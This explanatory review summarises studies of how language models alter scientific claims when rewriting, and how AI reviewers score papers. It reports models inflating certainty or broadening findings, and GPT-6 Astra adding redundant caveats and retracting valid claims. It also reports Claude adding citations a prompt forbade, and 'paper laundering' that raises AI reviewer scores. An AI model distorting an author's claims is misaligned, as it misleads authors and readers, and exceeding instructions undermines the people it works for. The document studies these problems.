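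There is no direct way to measure c(x) from a text. Earlier researchers trained classifiers to score one text at a time, but these give nearly everything a high score. One rated a sentence containing "suggested" at 0.997 for certainty, and the same sentence with "strongly support" at 0.999. Belem and colleagues therefore estimated δ by comparing the two versions. They gave both to a judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, as "Text A" and "Text B" and asked which one expressed its main finding more confidently. The options were clearly A, slightly A, no clear difference, slightly B and clearly B. They ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the texts. If both answers favoured the same version by different amounts, they used the weaker answer. If the answers contradicted each other, which happened in 7–13% of paraphrases and 10–18% of news rewrites, they recorded no difference.

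To check the judge, Belem and colleagues recruited 138 American adults with university degrees, who each compared 20 pairs from a pool of 240, and kept the answers of the 129 who passed quality checks. These participants agreed only weakly with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so for many pairs there may be no answer that most readers would give. The judge's answers still correlated better with the group's average than a typical participant's did (a rank correlation of 0.47 against 0.34).

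In another check, Belem and colleagues had models write less certain, more certain and equally certain versions of each finding. An early version of the judge recognised 99 of 100 less certain versions and 91 of 100 more certain ones. Of 100 equally certain versions, it called 9 more certain and 4 less certain. A few of these may be real differences, since three of the researchers also disagreed about which pairs were equal. Still, a model that never changed a finding's certainty would probably score about 10% on this measure, so the reported rates are likely somewhat too high.

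### Single sentences

The main experiment used 397 one-sentence findings from papers in fields such as biology, psychology and computer science. Five models paraphrased each finding in one sentence, then rewrote it as a *New York Times* journalist would. The models also paraphrased 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports and simplified them for patients.

| Model | Findings, paraphrased | Findings, as news | X-ray sentences, paraphrased | X-ray sentences, simplified | Firmer per more tentative, findings | Firmer per more tentative, X-rays |
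|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The models changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the findings they paraphrased. Three of them made scientific findings firmer 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them more tentative, while GPT-5.4 nano and Llama did both about equally often. Llama was the only model that softened X-ray sentences more often than it made them firmer.

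Many of the changes are easy to miss. One paper reported that the influence of workplace culture and peers "appears to" be a significant factor in antibiotic decisions, and Claude Haiku wrote that both heavily influence these decisions. Another suggested that the happiness response to a birth "may be" strongest for the first child, and Gemini wrote that it "is". Both paraphrases read well, and an author checking for errors of fact might not notice the change.

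The paraphrasing instructions probably inflated these figures. They told the model not to copy phrases from the original, so it had to replace "may be associated with" even when nothing was wrong with it. An author who asks for better grammar doesn't impose that rule. The news figures come from prompts that explicitly asked for journalism, which tends to drop hedges anyway. Belem and colleagues ran the same judge on news sentences that people had written about the same findings, and 23.9% differed in certainty from the paper, compared with 44–75% for the models. This comparison is rough because the journalists had other information and aims.

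Most of the shifts were also small. If only "clearly A" and "clearly B" count, the rate for news rewrites falls from 44–75% to 4.3–15.6%, depending on the model. Four of the five models still made findings clearly firmer 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as they made them clearly more tentative. An author who has a model write a press summary might therefore expect about one sentence in ten to change in a way that most readers would notice.

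The models increased certainty mostly in findings that needed hedging. Belem and colleagues compared the least certain quarter of the original findings with the most certain quarter. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano made 50–75% of the least certain findings firmer, and the models made 20–50% of the most certain ones more tentative. Room to shift can't explain this imbalance, because a confident sentence can become more tentative by as much as a tentative one can become firmer. Claude Haiku and Gemini also made about 20% of the most certain findings firmer.

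### Whole abstracts

The abstract experiment is closer to what authors do. Belem and colleagues took 500 abstracts from 2020, before ChatGPT, in five life and social sciences. They asked each model to rephrase the abstract at about the same length in an academic tone and, separately, to summarise its main finding in one sentence. The judge listed the claims that appeared in both the original and the rewrite and compared the certainty of each claim in the two versions. The table pools the claims from both tasks.

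| Model | Claims that changed in certainty | Claims that became firmer | Firmer per more tentative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 15.0% | 11.3% | 3.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.8% | 21.0% | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.8% | 22.7% | 10.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.4% | 15.8% | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.8% | 12.3% | 3.6 |

When Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrites abstracts, about 77.2% of the claims stay as certain as they were, 21% become firmer and 1.8% become more tentative. An abstract usually makes several claims, so the chance that at least one becomes firmer is higher than 21%. For an abstract with five claims, it would be 1 − 0.79⁵, or 69%, if each claim changed independently of the others.

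These rates are well below those for single sentences, perhaps because the model could keep the author's phrases this time. But the shifts were much more consistently toward greater certainty, even for the two models that had raised and lowered certainty about equally often on single findings. The one-sentence summaries may have contributed, because they leave little room for qualifiers.

Nobody has checked the abstract version of the judge against people, and Belem and colleagues present these results as initial evidence. If the judge tends to rate rewrites as firmer, as the early version did slightly (9 to 4) on the equally certain pairs, the ratios are too high. A bias of that size could account for much of GPT-5.4 nano's result, since 15% of claims changing at 3.1 to 1 is not far from what the early judge reported for those pairs, but it could not produce a ratio of 11 to 1.

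A rewrite can also strengthen a claim by making it broader, without making it sound more certain. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarised. They checked whether the summaries turned results about a study's participants into statements about everyone, moved past-tense results into the present tense, or turned descriptions into recommendations. One trial had found that a drug controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, and Llama 3.3 called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. For 100 medical articles, the odds of such a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries that experts had written for doctors.

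The Claude models in that study, up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did not broaden conclusions significantly more than the original abstracts did, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the models that raised certainty most in the later experiment. The two studies tested different models and measured different kinds of distortion, so a model that does well on one may still do poorly on the other.

### Repeated rewriting and larger models

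A manuscript may go through a model several times, for instance to be translated, polished and cut to a word limit. Belem and colleagues imitated this by having each model paraphrase its own output five times and comparing every round with the original. With scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first round. With X-ray sentences, shifts toward greater certainty kept accumulating. Claude Haiku had made 20% of the sentences more certain after one round and 40% after five, while the share it made less certain stayed flat. In one chain, the statement that there "could be" small amounts of fluid around the lungs became "may be present" and then "are present".

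The X-ray sentences had about three times as many hedging expressions per 100 words as the scientific ones, so they had more to lose at each step. Belem and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation. The result on scientific findings is mildly reassuring for authors because it suggests that a second or third rewrite does little further damage. But each chain repeated one request to one model, whereas authors revising a real manuscript make different requests and often use different programs.

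Larger models did somewhat better in two of the three families that Belem and colleagues compared. The table gives results for the news task, which had the highest rates.

| Model | News rewrites that changed in certainty | News rewrites that became firmer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.5% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 49.6% |
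| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8% | 40.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 48.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% |

Larger Claude models changed steadily fewer findings, but even Opus changed more than half. The GPT models changed about the same number at every size, but in a different direction. GPT-5.4 made 15.1% of the findings firmer and about 31% more tentative. The judge is also a GPT model and might be biased, but an older classifier unrelated to GPT also found that GPT-5.4 mini lowered certainty more often than it raised it. This weakens the general conclusion that models inflate certainty, and it fits the finding by Liao and colleagues that recent GPT models weaken claims when an author asks them to prepare a paragraph for peer review. On X-ray sentences, however, GPT-5.4 mostly raised certainty (it changed 19.0% of sentences and made 16.2% firmer),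 so the direction depends on the text and the request as well as on the model.

Belem and colleagues ran everything between March and May 2026, and their results cover no model released since.

### Asking the model to keep the certainty

Belem and colleagues tried to stop models from changing how certain a text sounds by adding instructions to the prompt. They first told the model to preserve the meaning, then also not to hallucinate, and finally also to preserve the original's degree of certainty.

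With all three instructions, the average distortion rate fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewrites. The first two instructions reduced both increases and decreases in certainty, so the models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Only the third roughly balanced the two. Among paraphrases, the share that became firmer fell from 26.7% to 19.4%, and the share that became more tentative fell from about 24% to about 21%.

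Errors that balance out matter less to someone averaging over thousands of papers, but the reader of one paper may still see a finding stated too firmly or too weakly. The paraphrasing prompt also made the task harder than necessary by telling the models to avoid copying phrases, since the safest way to preserve an author's certainty is to keep the original hedge. The news prompt had no such rule, yet about 42% of its rewrites still changed the certainty. Some of those changes are presumably noise in the judge.

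Hospital notes gave similar results. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, had three models summarise 1,200 clinical documents for other clinicians and rewrite them for patients, then checked 9,184 diagnoses and other findings that the originals had marked as absent, probable, possible or unresolved. When a model mentioned one of these findings, it kept the original level of certainty only 34–46% of the time, and in 38–45% of cases it dropped the qualifying phrase and stated the finding as definite. Telling the model to preserve uncertain statements raised the share it kept by 7 to 19 percentage points, to at most 63%. These figures are approximate because Du and colleagues used software to find the phrases, and it was right 82% of the time in their own check.

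A vaguer instruction can backfire. When Peters and Chin-Yee added a request not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of an overly broad conclusion nearly doubled. They suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, as telling people not to think of something makes them think of it, but they did not test this. An author who wants to protect the hedges in a manuscript should therefore name them in the request and still compare the two versions afterwards. Belem and colleagues suggest automating the comparison with a second model that checks each rewrite against its source and rejects those that change the certainty.

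### Why the rewrites sound surer

Shortening explains some of the increase in certainty. Hedges take up words, so a model that shortens a sentence tends to drop them, and shorter rewrites did raise certainty more often. But when Belem and colleagues looked only at news rewrites within one word of the original's length, several models still raised the certainty of about half of them.

Randomness in how models choose words does not explain the distortion either. When Belem and colleagues turned it off, so that each model always picked its most probable next word, distortion rose by 9% to 20%, and most of the added changes increased certainty. Peters and Chin-Yee, by contrast, found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at the least random setting. The results may conflict because Peters and Chin-Yee tested that setting on older models and measured breadth instead of certainty,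 but nobody has applied both measures to the same texts.

Belem and colleagues tested whether models express a claim more confidently when they agree with it, as they might when rewriting a hedged sentence about the link between smoking and cancer. They asked each model whether it supported or opposed each scientific claim and how strongly, combined the answers into one score, and compared the scores with the direction and size of the changes in certainty. They found no meaningful relationship (a rank correlation of about −0.1). This is evidence against the idea, though the test assumes that a model's stated opinion reflects whatever guides its rewriting.

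One possible explanation is that models learned the habits of each genre from their training text. Science journalists remove hedges, while radiologists have standard phrases for degrees of doubt, which would fit the lower rates for X-ray sentences. This explanation fits the news rewrites better than the paraphrases of findings, because academic prose is full of hedges and a model imitating it should keep them.

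The other possible cause is preference training, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind they prefer. If raters like confident answers, the model learns to give them. Belem and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models came to favour strong wording only after this training, and in which raters penalised expressions of doubt. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites similar work from 2025, which found that models favour decisiveness over admitting uncertainty. Peters and Chin-Yee also suspect preference training.

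One result from the hospital notes fits this account. When given definitions of the levels, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly classified a statement's certainty 78% of the time, but its own rewrites kept the right level in fewer than half of cases. It can evidently recognise a hedge and still fail to keep it, as one would expect if training had rewarded fluency more than fidelity. Most of the evidence for this account comes from models answering questions, though. Giving the same sentences to one model before and after preference training would be a much better test. Belem and colleagues leave separating these causes to future work.

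None of these experiments measures whether the original expressed the right amount of certainty. If an author hedged a solid result out of habit, a model that removed the hedge would be scored as distorting the text even though it made the claim more accurate. But the model has only the author's sentence and not the data, so it would improve the claim only by luck.

### Essays that change their argument

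A rewrite can change a text's argument without changing how certain it sounds. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write essays on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Of these, 28 used it little or only for information and advice, while the other 27, the heavy users, had it write much of the text. Another model then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among the 45 people who had no access.

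That is a relative increase, so a rise from 29% to 49%, for example, would count as 69%. The group of heavy users was also small, so a single essay shifts its share by almost four percentage points. The bigger problem is that people chose how much to use the model. Someone with no strong opinion about money might both rely on a chatbot and write a neutral essay. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the essays fail to convey what their writers think, but the questionnaire before the task asked about attitudes to AI and writing, not about money and happiness. The heavy users did rate their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than the control group rated theirs, but they were just as satisfied with them.

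In the other experiment, models revised existing essays. In 2021, 86 university students wrote about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with requests ranging from a general revision to grammar only. They represented each essay's content as a list of numbers and used these to measure how much each revision differed from its first draft. The models changed the essays more than the students did, and mostly in the same way, whereas the students' smaller changes varied. The models' versions were more formal, less personal and, by the researchers' account, friendlier to self-driving cars.

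The essays' meaning shifted even when the models were asked only to revise for grammar. One student had argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America was not ready for self-driving cars. In a grammar edit, Claude Haiku dropped the "perhaps" and wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The edit made the student's conclusion firmer but reversed the reason for it.

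According to the appendix, the model in the main grammar experiment also received the expert's comments. Many of these concerned the essay's claims, evidence and reasoning, so the model was being asked to fix much more than grammar. Without the comments, the grammar edits moved the essays by only 0.010 to 0.013 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini when the comments were included. Most of the shift therefore seems to come from the mixed instructions, which makes it less worrying for authors who only want proofreading. The "minimal" edits are also misnamed, because their prompt asked the model to rewrite the essay at about the same length.

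Evidence from student essays applies better to some parts of a paper than to others. A Discussion section is an argument, so a model that makes an essay more neutral or more enthusiastic could do the same there. A Results section has numbers and tables that limit how far the wording can drift, such as "4 points lower, 95% confidence interval 1 to 7". Researchers may also catch more of the changes, because they know their subject better than students writing a short essay on an assigned topic and have a reputation to protect. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), a model polished human-written papers paragraph by paragraph with instructions to preserve content such as the reported results, and several features of their language still moved towards those of model-written papers. The drift in style therefore also occurs in papers, but there is less evidence that the argument drifts.

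### Clinicians who correct the drafts

Since late 2023, University of California clinics have tried out two AI systems that listen to a visit and draft the doctor's note. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared the drafts with the notes clinicians signed, across 62,811 note sections.

In 4,803 sections, clinicians added hedges when rewriting passages of the draft that had none, and in 3,135 they removed every hedge from the passages they rewrote. When they replaced one hedging term with another, the most common change was from "likely" to "possibly" (71 times). In earlier interviews, clinicians said they "tend to hedge more in medicine", partly for legal protection.

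Some of this apparent caution comes from longer text. The clinicians' replacements were over 40% longer than the passages they replaced, so they would contain more hedging terms even at the same rate. Based on the averages that Zhou and colleagues report, the replaced draft text had about 29 hedging terms per 1,000 words, and the clinicians' replacements had about 30. The word list also includes "if" and "or", which often express no doubt. When the clinicians changed a hedge, they leaned modestly towards caution, with 3,440 sections becoming more uncertain and 2,516 more certain. We also cannot tell from the notes whether the systems had removed any hedges, because the drafts came from a conversation and there was no earlier text to compare them with.

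In about 90% of the sections, the clinicians made no replacements that involved a hedge. The drafts may have been cautious enough already, or the clinicians may not have had time to check.

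## Revising for reviewers: GPT models that narrow authors' claims

Most models in the rewriting experiments made findings sound more certain, but GPT-5.4 weakened findings more often than it strengthened them when rewriting them as news. Newer GPT models weaken claims much further when an author asks for a paragraph that will survive peer review. When Liao and colleagues tested this in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the authors' claims and retracted another 7.9%. Many of the retracted claims were overstated, but most of the caveats that models added gave a careful reader no new information.

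### How the experiment worked

Liao and colleagues set out to distinguish between two obvious reasons why a model might weaken claims. It could be correcting overstated results, in which case it should leave well-supported claims alone. Or the mention of reviewers could lead it to weaken claims in anticipation of criticism, in which case the weakening should disappear when the request doesn't mention review.

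The researchers took 77 paragraphs, averaging 128 words, from 20 peer-reviewed computer-science papers, 14 of them from a single language-processing conference. All 20 papers first appeared online before ChatGPT, so the authors wrote them without a chatbot. Some paragraphs compare the work with earlier research or list its contributions, and others analyse results or discuss what they mean. The researchers gave each model one paragraph at a time, with a sentence saying where in the paper it came from. They told the model that the author was submitting to a top conference and asked for a revision that "holds up under peer review". Twelve models revised each paragraph once: eight GPT versions from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.7.

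Liao and colleagues used another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to check each sentence of a rewrite against the original paragraph. It counted a sentence as an ungrounded qualification in three cases: if the sentence stated what the results do not show, if it raised a doubt that the original didn't contain, or if it limited a claim to "the evaluated settings" without naming them. Limitations that the authors had stated themselves did not count. The main measure is a rate:

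ungrounded qualifications per 100 words = 100 × (number of such sentences) / (number of words)

The second measure tracks the authors' claims. The same model listed about 480 claims in the original paragraphs and recorded whether each rewrite kept, strengthened, weakened, retracted or dropped the claim, or confined it to the tested settings. Liao and colleagues call a claim softened if the rewrite weakened or confined it, and retracted if the rewrite states that the claim doesn't hold, has not been shown, or holds only in a narrower form.

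To test the first measure, they planted sentences of known type in the original paragraphs. The checker caught 300 of 308 planted qualifications and wrongly flagged 8 of 133 ordinary claims and limitations. The second measure is less reliable. When two other models repeated the tracking on a sample of rewrites, both also found the most retractions in GPT-6 Astra's, but they often differed on which claims it had retracted.

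### What the models did to the claims

| Writer | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' originals | 0.04 | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.02 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.29 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.31 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.94 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.10 | 15% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.05 | 12% | 0.4% |
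| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.05 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.23 | 17% | 1.0% |

GPT-6 Astra added ungrounded qualifications at more than 20 times the rate in the authors' own paragraphs. It retracted 38 claims, and it retracted at least one in about 40% of the paragraphs that analyse results. No other model retracted more than five. In one paper, the authors concluded that ACML, their system for reducing messages between software agents, "is a general model". In its revision, GPT-6 Astra wrote that "these findings do not establish general applicability" and called for more tests.

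The study's title attributes the problem to GPT models in general, which is only partly fair. Grok 4.7 added nearly as many ungrounded qualifications as GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly in discussion paragraphs. GPT-6 Astra differed clearly from all the other models. Softening increased over the GPT series, but Liao and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 and later versions with high reasoning effort, which could explain some of the increase.

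The researchers also had the models write paragraphs from scratch, using a fact sheet for each of 16 papers. The request named a top conference but didn't mention reviewers. GPT-6 Astra again added the most ungrounded qualifications when analysing and discussing results, and put at least one in every discussion paragraph. Missing data can't be the reason, because the sheets listed every result, good or bad. The gaps between models were smaller than in rewriting, though.

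### Which requests bring out the caveats

When asked only to polish a paragraph, none of the twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra, added more ungrounded qualifications than the authors' originals contained. To find out what triggers the caveats, Liao and colleagues gave six models the paragraphs with seven different requests, and later tried two more requests on three of those models. The table shows most of the results for GPT-6 Astra.

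| Request | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Polish it | 9% | 0.2% |
| Polish it for submission to a top conference | 11% | 0.0% |
| Maximise the paper's chances of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 33% | 6.0% |
| Address the concerns a reviewer is likely to raise | 33% | 9.5% |
| Make it scientifically accurate | 31% | 6.6% |
| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31% | 3.1% |

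The request for scientific accuracy doesn't mention review, yet it led GPT-6 Astra to retract as many claims as the request about peer review did. So the second explanation, that the model weakens claims because it expects a reviewer, is only partly right. Any instruction to check the claims seems to be enough to cause retractions, and naming a reviewer's concerns adds to the effect. When the prompt named those concerns, even GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 added qualifications, though Opus retracted only 1.1% of claims.

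The bottom row is the least reassuring. Even when told to state each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants, as a careful author would want, GPT-6 Astra softened nearly a third of the claims. It had only the paragraph, which wasn't enough to determine what the evidence warranted.

Most authors revise more than once, usually in response to criticism. To imitate this, Liao and colleagues had each of four models write a critical review of a paragraph and then revise the paragraph to answer it, for three rounds. After one round, GPT-5.5 had retracted 10.8% of the claims, GPT-5.6 Sol 18.3% and GPT-6 Astra 25.3%, compared with 1.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. By the third round, the paragraphs were two to three times their original length, and 24–30% of the authors' claims had disappeared. In later rounds, Claude cited work published after the paper, although the prompt forbade new citations.

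These chains probably overstate what happens to a real manuscript. The prompt ruled out new experiments, so a model could answer a fair criticism only by conceding it or arguing around it. An author can also run the missing experiment, or tell the reviewer that the criticism is wrong. The critics were also models, and may have raised objections that human reviewers wouldn't have bothered to raise.

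### Was the caution deserved?

The model never had the evidence needed to tell whether retreating from a claim corrected an error or lost a valid point. So two PhD students read the full papers and judged what GPT-6 Astra had done to 58 claims when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. The tracker had marked 46 of these as retracted, and Liao and colleagues mixed in 12 others. The students worked separately and didn't know which model had written the rewrites.

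Both students found that the rewrite had changed 48 of the 58 claims. They agreed that 28 of these changes were warranted and 10 unnecessary, and disagreed or gave other answers on the rest. All 20 changes to claims that both considered overstated or contradicted by the paper were warranted, and all 4 changes to claims that both considered well supported were unnecessary. Changes to explanations of why a result occurred were harder to judge. Both students thought 6 of these 15 changes were warranted and 4 were not.

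GPT-6 Astra was right to narrow one paper's claim that a method for finding the important words in a text worked best on datasets of short sentences because these were simpler. It wrote that the comparison didn't separate sentence length from other differences between the datasets, a flaw that a reader can spot from the paragraph alone. It was wrong to remove another paper's claim that plain-language summaries from the journal *eLife* simplify more than others, which readability scores elsewhere in the paper confirm. GPT-6 Astra saw only one paragraph, and replaced the claim with a warning that the length of the summaries and who wrote them can't show how much they simplify.

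The students were more reluctant than the tracker to call a change a retraction. Both used that label for only 18 of the 58 claims, and none of the 18 was a claim that both thought well supported. The tracker's 46 retractions are 9.5% of all the claims, while 18 would be under 4%. But when two other models repeated the tracking on a sample, each found 17 retractions, against the original tracker's 11. The 7.9% figure for the main experiment could therefore be too high or too low, though no other model comes near GPT-6 Astra in any of the counts.

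The added caveats did worse. The students judged 60 of them, 36 by GPT-6 Astra and 12 each by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. They agreed that 16 were warranted, 3 were wrong and 36 were redundant, meaning they were not wrong but told a careful reader nothing new, often because the authors had already limited the claim. About a quarter of the caveats were therefore useful, which is acceptable if the author reads them all and deletes the rest, but poor if the author pastes in the result.

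The percentages are based on only two students and 60 caveats, and all the papers are in computer science. The models also worked from single paragraphs. An author who uploads the whole manuscript might see fewer claims narrowed unnecessarily, although the fact-sheet results suggest that more information wouldn't remove the caveats altogether.

### Firmer in one experiment, weaker in another

These results seem to conflict with the experiments in which rewriting mostly made findings sound surer, but the studies differ in request, model generation, text and measure. Belem and colleagues asked for paraphrases, summaries and news stories, none of which calls for a model to look for weak points. The closest match in Liao and colleagues' study is polishing, which added no caveats and softened only 3–11% of claims. The newest GPT model that Belem and colleagues tested was GPT-5.4, which came before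 the jump in caveats. Their texts were single findings and abstracts, mostly from outside computer science, and the findings that became firmer were mainly tentative ones, with hedges that a rewrite could remove. A paragraph that announces a general model instead contains a boast that a rewrite can tone down. Belem and colleagues' judge compared how certain two versions sound, whereas Liao and colleagues counted caveats and narrowed claims, and their main figures leave out any claim that grew stronger. The same rewrite could therefore count as surer on one measure and narrower on the other. In an invented example, a model changes an author's statement that a method "may help with long documents" to say that it "improved accuracy on both long-document datasets", which sounds surer but claims less. Neither team ran both measures on the same rewrites. For now, the request seems to matter most,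 so an author who asks for a paraphrase should check for lost hedges, and one who asks a recent GPT model to prepare a paper for reviewers should check for new caveats.

### AI reviewers like the caveats, readers don't

If reviewers reward caveats, authors have a reason to keep them whether or not they are needed. Liao and colleagues had two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, act as reviewers and score paragraphs from 1 to 10. Each reviewer saw two rewrites of the same original by the same model, one polished and one revised to address a reviewer's concerns. The revised versions scored higher for all four models that wrote them. GPT-6 Astra's revised versions scored 1.2 points higher overall and 1.8 points higher for soundness, which the prompt defined as how well the claims match the evidence in the paragraph. The reviewers complained about excessive caution five times as often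 in GPT-6 Astra's revised versions as in its polished ones, but even the reviews with this complaint gave higher scores than the polished versions received.

The two versions differ in more than their caveats, so Liao and colleagues had Grok 4.7 delete the ungrounded qualifications from 144 revised paragraphs and change nothing else. Scores fell by 0.8 points overall and 1.1 for soundness. Shorter length may explain part of the drop, because it was three times as large in the paragraphs with the heaviest deletions as in those with the lightest. But scores still fell by 0.4 points in the paragraphs with the lightest deletions, which lost under 15% of their words.

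The soundness score is more reasonable than it looks, because the reviewers saw only one paragraph and were told to assume that its numbers were right and the rest of the paper competent. Under those instructions, a claim that stays within what the paragraph shows should score well. But the reviewers couldn't tell a caveat the reader needs from one the authors had dealt with earlier in the paper.

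Two reviewer models are also a small sample. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated the same 150 papers, and the rank correlations between pairs of reviewers ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. Three of the six recommended at least a weak accept for 96% or more of the papers, although the conference they came from accepts about 27% of submissions. Since AI reviewers can disagree this much, a preference shared by two models may not extend to a third.

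Human readers found the paragraphs revised for reviewers harder to read than the polished ones, although both AI reviewers had given the revised versions higher marks for clarity. Four senior PhD students in computer science each read 20 of GPT-6 Astra's paragraphs, half polished and half revised, without knowing where they came from. On a seven-point scale, they rated the revised paragraphs 5.05 for ease of reading, against 5.75 for the polished ones, and 3.60 for the effort needed to understand them, against 2.55. Relative to the length of the scale, the largest drop was in how sure the authors seemed, from 4.35 to 3.38 out of 5.

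The study had only four readers, so the result could easily depend on who they were. They answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so either the caveats did not harm understanding or the questions were too easy to show it. Liao and colleagues also asked them about the experience of reading, not whether they would accept the paper, and a human reviewer might find a paragraph tiresome but still rate it higher for its modest claims.

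### Hedges and caveats get opposite scores

The other October 2026 experiment on this question seems at first to point the opposite way. Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested rewritten versions of papers from the machine-learning conference ICLR and found that AI reviewers preferred confident wording to tentative wording, sometimes by enough to change a decision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the confident versions an average of 4.6 and the tentative ones 4.2, on either side of the 4.5 that the researchers treated as the bar for acceptance. Only the confident version cleared the bar in 21.0% of papers, and only the tentative one did in 2.8%. Chance alone can't explain this imbalance, because when the researchers varied how native the English sounded, Sonnet's decisions flipped about equally often in each direction (7.5% and 8.5% of papers).

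The size of the effect depends on the reviewer. GPT-5.5 scored the two versions 3.6 and 3.5. Two of the open models scored nearly every paper far above the acceptance threshold, so changes in their scores almost never changed their decisions.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues then altered hedges and boosters separately and had three of the reviewers score the results. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three. Removing boosters had a smaller effect, which was statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6, and adding boosters to the tentative versions didn't reliably raise scores.

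Liao and colleagues' reviewers raised scores for caution and these reviewers lowered them, but the two kinds of caution are different. The tentative papers had far more hedges than the originals but the same scope, so they claimed as much while sounding less sure. A sentence like "these comparisons do not separate length from difficulty" firmly states a specific limit, which may leave a reviewer with one objection fewer. This explanation fits both results, but nobody has tested it by giving the same reviewers both kinds of edit. The setting may matter too, since one study used whole papers and the other single paragraphs.

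A third experiment gives some support to the idea that reviewers like a mixture of hedged and emphatic wording. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave a model the source files of 60 ICLR 2026 papers with an AI review of each, and asked it to rewrite them, which they call "paper laundering". A rewrite costs about $0.25 and involves no new experiments, yet the average score from AI reviewers rose by 0.45 points out of 10. The rewritten papers had more hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", and more emphatic ones, such as "strong" and "robust". Some also contained interpretations that the results did not support. Higher scores can therefore accompany both weakened and inflated claims in the same paper. The papers also became more alike, with the average similarity of their abstracts and introductions rising by 6.5%.

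### Reviews written by models

How much authors gain by pleasing AI reviewers depends on how many of their reviewers are AI. The best-known estimate for ICLR 2026 comes from *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025). Emi ran a detector over all the conference's public reviews, and it classed 15,899 of them, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. It found some AI involvement, including editing, in more than half. Emi works for Pangram, which sells the detector, but he also tested it on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, and it classed none of them as fully AI-generated.

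A detector that raises few false alarms on old reviews may still misjudge whether a model wrote a review or only refined it. *Sem-Detect* (2026) applied another detector to the reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers. Pangram's tool classified 24% of these reviews as fully AI-generated and 32% as written by people and refined by a model. The other detector put these shares at 5% and 61%. Both find AI use in more than half of the reviews, but their estimates of the fully AI-generated share differ by a factor of nearly five.

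Abdulhai and colleagues used Pangram's labels to compare human and fully AI reviews of about 9,000 papers that had at least one of each. Comparing reviews of the same paper removes differences in quality between papers. In their abstract, the researchers say that the AI reviews scored papers one point higher, but the averages in the body of their paper are 4.43 and 4.13, a gap of 0.3 points. An earlier estimate for ICLR 2024, cited in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026), also suggests a modest gap, with the AI-assisted review giving the higher score in 53.4% of pairs.

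The reviews also differed in what they discussed. Abdulhai and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the strengths and weaknesses in each review. Human reviewers were 32% more likely than AI reviewers to list clarity as a strength and 58% more likely to list it as a weakness. AI reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility and 84% more likely to mention scalability. If AI reviews mention clarity less, authors whose paragraphs are full of caveats are less likely to be told that the writing is unclear.

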